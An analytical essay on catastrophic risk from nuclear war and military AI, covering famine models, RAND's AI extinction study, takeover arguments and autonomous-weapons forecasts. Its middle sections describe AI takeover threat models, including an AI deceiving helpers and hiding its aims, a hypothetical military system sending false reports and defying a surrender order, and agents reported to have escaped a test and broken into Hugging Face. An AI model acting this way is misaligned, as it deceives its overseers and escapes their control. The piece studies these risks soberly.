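American planners made some of the earliest estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill. Maas and colleagues cite the US war plan of 1962, which would have killed about 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled an estimate of up to 600 million deaths once radioactive fallout had spread to other countries.

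These estimates left out the effect on food. Since the 1980s, some scientists have warned of a "nuclear winter". Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the rain clouds, so rain could not wash it out. The soot would block some sunlight for years, and crops would fail in countries that no bomb had hit.

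Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known recent estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled the weather, crops, fisheries and livestock after nuclear wars of different sizes. The table shows three of their cases, which assume a world population of 6.7 billion.

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small bombs | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
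| India and Pakistan, 500 larger bombs | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 bombs | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, hunger kills far more people than the bombs do. More than a billion people survive even the largest war in this model, and the think tank RAND also concluded that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

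The number of people "at risk" depends greatly on how the term is defined. Maas and colleagues cite an older estimate that a war with about 100 bombs would put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, eight times the figure in the first row for a war of the same size. The older estimate included people whose food supply would become insecure, while Xia and colleagues counted those who would have nothing left to eat if everyone else received enough to live on.

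Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the world. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires after a war with 100 small bombs and found that too little would do so to cause much cooling. Robock and colleagues replied that the team had modelled an area with too little fuel. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel a city contained. The 1991 oil well fires in Kuwait were a partial test. Some scientists had predicted widespread cooling, but most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were regional. A burning city might send its smoke higher, though, because a single fire could cover many square kilometres.

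In 2025, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found large uncertainties at each step, from the number of weapons to the effects on farming. It called for better data and comparisons between models. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

Whether a small nuclear war would be a global catastrophe depends on which side is right about soot. The bombs in the first row would kill 27 million people, but nearly all of them in South Asia, so the war would count as global under Maas and colleagues' definition only if famine or fallout also killed people elsewhere. A war between the United States and Russia would meet the definition even without a nuclear winter, because the bombs alone would kill hundreds of millions of people in North America, Europe and Asia.

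The famine estimates also depend on what survivors do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters calculated that the world could in principle feed everyone even after a severe nuclear winter. People would have to keep trading, move crops to warmer places, eat grain that they now feed to animals, and quickly scale up production of unusual foods such as seaweed. Governments would have to organise all this just after a nuclear war, possibly without ports, fuel or working banks, so deaths would probably fall between the two estimates.

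## Whether human extinction could happen by accident

Even in the worst famine estimate for a nuclear war, more than a billion people survive. The fourth premise would be true only if the survivors also died, or if humanity permanently lost its prospects while many people lived on. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the possible causes, says that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

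### RAND's three cases

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, of RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the few attempts to work out in detail how AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success, as Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

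They looked first at nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they think some people would probably survive. Sharing out 8.2 billion people among 12,000 warheads gives about 680,000 each, more than three times Aguirre's figure for a strike on San Francisco, and most of the world is far less crowded than San Francisco. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. (The comparison with the meteor is weaker than it sounds, since a smaller disaster might still be big enough to kill us.)

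RAND concluded that strict safeguards prevent an AI from starting such a war "at present", but that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of nuclear decisions or an AI broke into it, according to the Associated Press report *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet put nuclear war and the resulting famine in its highest category, threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. Malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons, is in the same category. An accompanying editorial said that both remain unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The commission was more pessimistic than RAND about nuclear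 war partly because it asked what could cause extinction, while RAND wanted a scenario that conclusively would.

RAND's second case was disease, which it considered a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
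|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |
| 99.99999 percent | 820 |

The population falls below a few thousand only in the last row. A disease also kills only the people it reaches, so if 1 percent of humanity avoided infection, at least 82 million people would survive however deadly it was. RAND therefore saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction, since an AI would have to kill them some other way.

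This arithmetic somewhat understates the risk, because the survivors would be scattered. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left and most villages would have none. Survivors might struggle to find each other, let alone grow food. RAND's researchers could not tell whether the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length.

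The third case was deliberate heating of the planet. RAND thinks people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it says AI's role is unclear.

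The study is less reassuring than its reputation suggests. Its researchers started with the hypothesis that AI had no way to kill everyone. They ruled out nuclear weapons as a way to do this, could not rule out disease, and found that the gases might disprove the hypothesis.

### What a faulty weapon lacks

The researchers also identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

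1. It would need the aim of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would need to keep working without people to maintain it.

They concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of these. Vermeer wrote that none of their scenarios "could happen by accident", and the study says that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking" it.

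Whether an AI is trying to kill everyone matters because a method that killed people in cities would not reach survivors in submarines, on remote islands or at Antarctic research stations. An AI with that aim could look for another way to kill them, which a faulty drone repeating the same mistake could not do.

The table applies these conditions to a drone fleet with a shared fault, a weapon built to refuse some orders, and a highly capable AI that resists being stopped.

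| Condition | Malfunction | Refusal | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of extinction | No | No | Not necessarily, though its goal may conflict with people's survival |
| Control of key physical systems | Only its own weapons | Only its own weapons, which it may hold back | Whatever people connect it to, and whatever it can break into |
| Human help and concealment | Only by luck, as when a ground crew believes a false report | No, since the order visibly goes undone | Possible, if it can plan and use language |
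| Carrying on without people | Only until fuel or ammunition runs out | No | Not with today's machines |

The faulty fleet meets part of the second condition and little else. A larger fleet would kill more people, but it would still lack an aim, a way to deceive people and a power supply. A weapon that refuses instructions is even further from meeting the conditions. It could leave a city undefended, but somebody else would have to attack the city.

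*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably lead to extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. This is a fair warning not to wait for a superintelligence before worrying. But it doesn't support the claim that a faulty drone could cause extinction, because being able to recognise vehicles doesn't bring a drone closer to being able to deceive people or run a power station.

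There are two better objections to RAND's claim that extinction could not be an accident. The first is that, as the study itself warns, a small surviving population could be at high risk of dying out in the next natural catastrophe. Suppose a war started by mistake left a viable population that needed 300 years to recover, and each century brought a 5 percent chance of another disaster that killed everyone left. The chance of extinction would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). The figures are invented, but they illustrate how humanity could die out without anyone wanting it to. The war would still have to kill nearly everyone first, which is far beyond what a drone fleet could do.

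The other objection is that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turned the whole Earth into paper clip factories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that an AI need not be hostile to cause a catastrophe.

This weakens RAND's first condition but not the other three. An AI that wanted the whole planet for factories would still have to control machinery, overcome people who objected and keep the electricity on. It would also need a reason to keep going when the remaining people were no longer in its way.

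Vermeer concedes that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". In that case, extinction could be an accident on the developers' part, even if the machine caused it on purpose. Testers who looked only for faulty parts might miss this danger.

### Whether a conqueror has to kill everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam nonprofit, replied to RAND's study soon after it appeared. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods, and that people cannot reliably predict what something much more intelligent than they are would do. But its main objection was that an AI would not have to start by killing everyone. People who seize power usually kill enough of their opponents to make the rest give up. After taking control, an AI could cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any method and over any length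 of time.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands then surrendered. The country had 9 million inhabitants, so the bombing killed about one in every 7,800. At the same rate, conquering the whole world would take about 1.05 million deaths, just over the threshold used here for a global catastrophe.

Conquering the Netherlands took more than the bombing, though. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its troops held much of the country, and about 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. The Germans had also threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and the Dutch commander had good reason to believe them. An AI would need to make an equally believable threat to nearly 200 countries, some of which have nuclear weapons.

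The surrender also gave Germany less than the Observatory implies. The queen and the government had escaped to London, and the Dutch navy and colonies stayed in the war. The occupation ended after five years because other countries' armies defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, but it would have had to defeat those armies to gain control.

The German occupation of the Netherlands partly supports the Observatory's argument that an attacker can take control first and kill people afterwards. The Nazis murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population, and Dutch officials, police and railway workers helped to round them up and deport them. Those helpers could expect to survive. An AI trying to kill everyone would also have to kill its human helpers, so it would have to deceive them until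 the end or replace them with machines.

The Dutch example is good evidence that a conqueror can win control of a country by killing a small share of its people. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could become such a conqueror, and it does not establish that extinction would follow.

An AI that had already taken control could meet RAND's four conditions one at a time, whereas RAND imagined an AI that would need to meet them all during one campaign of killing. It could keep human engineers for decades while it built machines to replace them, and it might adopt the goal of eliminating people only after it no longer needed them. If the AI stayed in control, the fourth condition would therefore be less of a barrier than it seems.

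An AI might also win some control by persuasion. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a follow-up to this dispute, describes an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI locked in a box and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He often succeeded, even though he had only human powers of persuasion. This is weak evidence about guards at a missile base, because nothing terrible would happen if the gatekeeper in the game gave in.

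### Permanent rule without extinction

The fourth premise would also be true if an AI took control forever and let people live. RAND deliberately left this out. Sienicki and Sienicki include it, along with a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, and they split the total risk into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss after such a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 2 percent chance of happening and Q is 95 percent. The chance of a disaster followed by permanent loss is then 0.1 percent. If there is also a 0.3 percent chance that people gradually hand over power and can never get it back, the total is 0.4 percent, and three-quarters of it comes from futures without any great disaster. Counting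 how many people could survive a plague or a war would leave out that larger part.

But the claim that a collapse or takeover would be permanent needs separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a very long collapse may be recoverable, and that delegating decisions to machines does no lasting harm while people can still reclaim those decisions. A takeover that lasted five years, like the German occupation, would not count as permanent. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to prevent every later revolt, keep its hardware working and avoid any mistake serious enough for people to exploit.

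Experiments can't settle much of this. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) explains that nobody should test whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't, and that even indirect tests usually require building more powerful AI. So experts still disagree sharply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the current course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of causing extinction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that such arguments "just don't really hold water". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over these dangers, admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

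### What military systems would add

Suppose a government puts one AI system in charge of its drones, air defences and supply orders, and training has made the system value territory above everything else. When the government agrees to give up a province, the system sends false reports and keeps the drones flying. The government has lost control of an army, which could be disastrous for the region. To rule the world, the system would also have to defeat or deceive every other army, while keeping enough power stations and factories running to supply itself.

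Military systems would make some of this easier. The weapons already exist, and soldiers are used to following orders that arrive on a screen without an explanation. Secrecy could help too. On a classified network, fewer outsiders can notice that something is wrong, and the company that made the model may be unable to see how the military uses it or switch it off, as with Anthropic and the Pentagon.

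On the other hand, armed forces guard their systems better than most organisations do. They keep some networks separate from the internet, check who is giving orders, and employ people to look for spies and traitors. An AI that didn't already have access to military systems might find a civilian target much easier. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 had no military connection, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models. Klare (2026) concludes from the incident, in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, that superintelligent AI will pursue its own interests. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the agents were apparently looking for information about their test scores. But the incident shows that AI agents can gain access that nobody meant to give them.

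An AI might also take control of machines outside the military. RAND has warned that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI. In *Robot Insurgency*, a RAND exercise, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because the exercise assumes that AI can mount such an attack, it tests how a government might respond but provides no evidence that the attack is likely.

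How much military systems matter therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe. They would add little if an AI wanted to kill everyone directly. Nuclear weapons are the only military arsenal among RAND's three cases, and RAND rejected that case. The other two depend more on laboratories and chemical plants, and it would take an implausible number of ordinary drones to reach everyone. Weapons would be much more useful to an AI that wanted to take control by threatening people, because a threat like the one to Utrecht works only if people believe it.

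All this assumes an AI far more capable than a drone's targeting software. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the New York Times in September 2026 that "we are very far away" from AI that could escape from a laboratory and kill millions (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity*). Etzioni worries more about an escaped virus. AI is improving so quickly that "very far away" may not mean many years. But better reasoning alone would not give an AI the factories and power supplies it would need to survive without us.

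### War and hasty deployment

Vermeer's concession that someone might build a dangerous AI unintentionally raises the question of when that would be most likely. War is one answer. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at wars other than direct fights between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars, and wars between a great power and a smaller country. They suggest three ways in which such wars could increase the harm from losing control of advanced AI:

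- **Haste.** Governments short of time and soldiers might deploy AI before making it safe, especially if safety measures made it slower or less capable.
- **More power.** In a long war, a weakened state might let AI replace missing officials, analysts and commanders. A system with a hidden goal would then have more information and authority.
- **Poorer detection.** When many people and AI systems interact in a war, it becomes harder to notice a failure, trace it to its source and intervene.

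War might tempt a government to deploy an AI system too hastily. Suppose a government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of losing a war, and that an untested AI system would cut this to 30 percent. It considers losing control of the AI twice as bad as losing the war. Deployment then looks worthwhile if the chance of losing control is below 15 percent (0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.60). In peacetime, if the same system cut the chance of defeat from 2 percent to 1 percent, the government would accept only a 0.5 percent chance of losing control, which is one-thirtieth of the risk it would accept in the war. If the AI could do harm far beyond the battlefield, other countries would share that risk without having agreed to it.

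However, commanders want weapons they can rely on. A system that ignores orders endangers its own side, so an army might reject it for purely military reasons. Kempkey and colleagues accept this, and say the argument depends on how much speed or capability armies must give up for safety. They also note that AI could make failures easier to detect, and that giving it more power could be less dangerous, or even reduce the danger, if it assisted human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

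They call this the most speculative of their three main hypotheses and don't quantify it, because they think numbers would give a false impression of precision. The hypothesis also depends on smaller states or armed groups getting AI capable enough to escape control, and they don't predict when that might happen.

Russia's apparent use of drones that nobody could recall offers some support for the first suggestion. It is evidence that an army under pressure will give up some control over a simple weapon with one warhead. An army might be more careful with an AI system that could turn the army's whole arsenal against it, but it might take that risk if it were losing badly enough.

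## Military AI as a cause of catastrophe or a contributor to other dangers

Suppose a stray autonomous drone destroys a warning radar and sets off a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The drone itself may have killed only three soldiers. The billion deaths would count among the dangers of military AI, but also among the dangers of nuclear weapons. People who argue about whether weapons that ignore instructions threaten humanity often agree on what such a drone could do, and disagree only about whether to attribute the deaths to military AI or to nuclear weapons.

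A direct cause of a catastrophe does the killing itself, as a swarm would if it hunted down a million people. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without directly causing it. The stray drone that sets off a nuclear war is a risk factor, because nuclear explosions and hunger do nearly all the killing. Maas and colleagues ask whether military AI is a global catastrophic risk in its own right, and treat it mainly as a contributor to other risks.

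A risk factor can matter more than many direct causes. Toby Ord estimates that wars between great powers effectively add more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. If autonomous weapons made such wars 10% more likely (an invented figure), they would add about 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000. Adding this to an estimate of the risk from great-power war that already accounts for AI would count the same risk twice.

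The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from national security to show how a risk factor works:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI may increase all three factors. More countries could afford to attack with drones, complicated software could hide more faults, and people could have less time to limit the damage. If each factor rose by 10 percent, the total risk would rise by 33 percent (1.1³ = 1.331). A drone with a faulty sensor is only a vulnerability. However, the report, which Aguirre's Future of Life Institute helped to fund, adds that threat and vulnerability become hard to separate if people lose control of a powerful AI system, because weak oversight then lets the system itself become the threat.

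### Aguirre's expected-loss calculation

Aguirre considers escalation the most worrying effect of autonomous weapons, and estimated its cost in 2020. The calculation has three inputs:

1. The chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, which published estimates put at between 0.5 and 20 percent.
2. The number of people such a war would kill, which Aguirre put at one to seven billion in the first year.
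3. The effect of autonomous weapons, which Aguirre assumed would raise the chance of war by a tenth. This means a tenth of the existing chance, so 10 percent would become 11 percent and not 20.

Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives the range:

0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion = 500,000 expected deaths

0.1 × 0.20 × 7 billion = 140 million expected deaths

Expected deaths are an average over all possible futures. In most of them there is no nuclear war, so the weapons kill no one in this way, but in a few, billions of people die.

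A sceptical reader pointed out in reply to Aguirre that using the middle of each range gives a result much nearer the bottom than the top. If a war that would kill four billion people has a 10 percent chance of happening, raising that chance by a tenth, to 11 percent, adds 40 million expected deaths. The top figure of seven billion is close to what the worst famine estimate would imply for today's population, so it depends on the assumption that survivors do little to adapt.

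Newer forecasts of nuclear war are near the lower end of Aguirre's range. In a survey described in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, gave 1 percent. If the war killed a billion people, raising these chances by a tenth would add five million expected deaths under the experts' estimate and one million under the superforecasters'. If it killed 10 million, the increases would be 50,000 and 10,000, so the size of the war matters much more here than the disagreement between the two groups.

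### How much added risk cancels the gain

The main humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that machines can be destroyed in place of soldiers. Aguirre compares the lives this would save with the lives it would put at risk. Suppose *N* soldiers would die if people fought a particular war, and *M* people would die if that war led to a nuclear war. The chance of it leading to a nuclear war is *Pₙ* if people fight and *Pᵧ* if autonomous weapons replace them.

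expected deaths with soldiers = *N* + *Pₙ* × *M*

expected deaths with autonomous weapons = *Pᵧ* × *M*

Replacing the soldiers saves lives only if the added chance of nuclear war, multiplied by its deaths, is less than the number of soldiers saved:

(*Pᵧ* − *Pₙ*) × *M* < *N*

If a nuclear war would kill one billion people, raising its probability by 0.005 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 1.005 percent, would cancel the benefit of saving 50,000 soldiers. That increase is 50,000 ÷ 1 billion, or one in 20,000. If the war would kill 10 million people, the break-even increase would be 100 times larger, at half a percentage point.

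Aguirre thought that such a war would kill tens of thousands of soldiers at most. The war in Ukraine has probably killed several hundred thousand, so a higher figure is realistic. But if only one side has autonomous weapons, the other side's soldiers still die.

The same sceptical reader looked at all wars together. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years, or 435,000 over twenty, which is roughly the period of the newer nuclear forecasts. If the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people rose by just over 0.04 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel out the twenty-year saving. That is a relative increase of about 4 percent in the superforecasters' estimate and less than 1 percent in the experts'.

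The reader accepted that Aguirre's 10 percent increase would outweigh the lives saved, but thought that figure too pessimistic. No one can measure the chance of nuclear war precisely enough to tell whether it has risen by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The rule is still useful because it shows that a commander can save soldiers in every war for decades while making the world more dangerous without any visible sign.

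### Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

Aguirre's third input is an assumption. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war a tenth less likely, the same multiplication would give between 500,000 and 140 million lives saved. So the argument depends on whether these weapons raise the chance of war at all.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons make leaders more willing to start wars. Soldiers' deaths make a war unpopular at home, which discourages leaders from starting one. Replacing soldiers with machines weakens this restraint. A government could invade a weak country with less opposition from its own voters. Against an equally strong country, it might risk small clashes that could grow into a larger war.

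Their argument doesn't depend on weapons ignoring instructions or on superhuman AI. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. If each war killed 40 percent fewer people but wars became twice as common, total deaths would still rise by 20 percent (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Better engineering would make this worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. They expect weaker countries that can't kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination instead.

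*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of troops. But a government that is more willing to launch a raid is not necessarily more willing to risk a nuclear war, which would kill its own citizens even if machines did the fighting.

Aguirre adds a reason to expect escalation even if leaders are no more willing to fight. Commanders want to predict what their autonomous weapons will do. But when such weapons fight each other, an enemy who can predict a weapon can beat it, so designers have to make it flexible and hard to predict, as well as fast. The result could be the kind of flash war that Scharre describes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists unanticipated escalation among the new risks of AI-powered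 weapons, along with poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weaker human oversight.

The sceptical reader doubted that history shows people going to war more readily as their weapons become more precise, since governments mostly fight over national interests. The reader also argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start, so there could be more frequent clashes but fewer large wars.

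Events between the United States and Iran support both sides. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing a predicted 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew. But in January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, an attack that would have been much riskier with soldiers on the ground. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. Its air defences, on alert for an American response, then mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. People controlled both drones remotely, so these cases are evidence about uncrewed weapons but not about autonomy.

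Autonomous weapons probably make small attacks more likely, because they make them cheaper and safer for the attacker. Their effect on nuclear war is much less certain. The argument that they could make conflicts faster and less predictable is more convincing than the argument that they make leaders more willing to fight, because it applies even to leaders who badly want to avoid a nuclear war. But it doesn't justify an estimate of 10 percent over one of 1 percent, and cheap defensive drones might prevent some wars by making invasions harder to win.

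### Recent estimates of the risk

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, which asked AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of AI causing one by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030. If it progresses rapidly, the median estimate was 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15 percent for one from any cause. The slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, already looks out of date.

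Forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI depend partly on whether they think of AI as a cause of catastrophe or a contributor to other dangers. Those who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the dangers that don't come from AI as large, separate risks. Two people could therefore expect the same nuclear war, for the same reasons, and give different figures for the risk from AI.

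Military systems featured more in a question about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Fifty deaths would be a local accident on the scale used here. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

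Some alarming figures depend on similarly broad definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts in an MIT study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, and so did "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

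Estimates of extinction itself vary even more. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Ord's estimates for the coming century are one in ten for AI that does not share human goals and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. The same review cites other researchers who call extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely. In a survey it also cites, 38 to 51 percent of 2,778 AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

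These numbers record what people believe. According to the review, reliable probabilities are hard to assign because researchers studying extinction have to deal with very rare events, unprecedented developments, or several dangers affecting one another. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Most of these estimates also concern AI in general, so they can't be used as the chance that weapons that ignore instructions will kill everyone.

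### Five dangers compared

An engineered pandemic is a useful comparison because it doesn't require a machine that ignores instructions. A virus can also keep multiplying after it escapes, whereas a drone stops when its battery runs out. People could release the disease deliberately or by accident. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory got its licence back after repairs, and two weeks later there was another leak.

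| Danger | Trigger | Must a machine act against instructions? | Plausible scale | Chance of extinction | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning weapon | A fault, a misreading or a wrong command | Yes | A few deaths, or thousands if a large fleet shares the fault | Close to zero unless it sets off something larger | Good for single accidents, but no known case of a whole fleet failing this way |
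| Mass drone attack | An order from a government or armed group | No | Thousands to millions | Very low; Turchin's guess is about 1 percent | Good production figures, but no attack of this kind has happened |
| Nuclear escalation | A deliberate decision, a false warning or a mistaken strike | No, though it could start that way | Tens of millions to several billion | Low, as many people would probably survive | Real false alarms and detailed models, which disagree about soot and famine |
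| Engineered pandemic | A deliberate or accidental release | No | Up to billions | Disputed, from "extremely low" to Ord's one in 30 | Natural epidemics and laboratory leaks, but no engineered pandemic |
| AI takeover | A highly capable AI pursuing a goal at odds with people's wishes | Usually | Up to everyone | Disputed, from negligible to more than one in ten | Laboratory tests and a few real incidents, with the rest mostly expert judgement |

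Of these dangers, malfunctioning weapons are the best supported by evidence but the smallest in scale. An AI takeover could do far more harm, but the evidence for it is much more indirect. Weapon accidents do not prove that a takeover could cause deaths on that scale.

Of the dangers in the table, nuclear escalation is the one where a disobedient weapon could contribute most to a global catastrophe, but Payne's simulated crises showed that escalation doesn't require a machine to disobey. An off switch that always worked would reduce the first danger a great deal and the third only a little.

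### What to do first

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI more likely. *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022) sets out its case. Large campaigns against "killer robots" concentrate on harm to civilians, so few people study how faster decisions, more complicated systems and too much trust in machines could start a major war. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* recommends that donors support both this research and confidence-building measures between the states most likely to use the weapons, rather than a treaty banning the weapons. Confidence-building measures reduce mistrust through openness and cooperation without limiting how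 many weapons a state has.

The nuclear survey offers some support for these priorities. Respondents judged a crisis communication system linking several countries to be the most promising way to reduce the risk, ahead of better-known proposals such as a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In *AI in military decision-making* (2025), Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, calls the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

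Founders Pledge has not dismissed the direct danger from drones. Its 2026 update, *What happens when war gets automated?*, says that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, compared with Aguirre's estimate of $400. It also cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a war before 2035. Forecasts like this have a mixed record. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, resolved "no".

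Aguirre would rather have a treaty, starting with a ban on small drones that hunt people, partly because it would give rival countries practice at making the international agreements that advanced AI may one day need. Advanced AI and autonomous weapons both involve arms races, secrecy and machines that are hard to predict, and both have military uses.

Sceptics in the replies doubt the practice would help. One asked whether the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had taught anyone much about governing advanced AI, and suggested that countries might find it easier to agree on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre answered that the ban on biological weapons is a better comparison, and that few people care enough about supercomputers to demand an agreement. Another reader pointed out that countries can fail to stop an arms race even when they all know they would be better off without it,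 because each fears the others will cheat. If the most dangerous AI comes from companies building commercial products, a weapons treaty may also be of little help.

Checking compliance would be harder than it was with missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, which they did by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No instrument can yet show what an AI system will do in a war. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on ways to verify compliance, but accept that it may be too early for formal limits. This supports Founders Pledge's preference for smaller steps, although waiting gives armies time to become dependent on the weapons.

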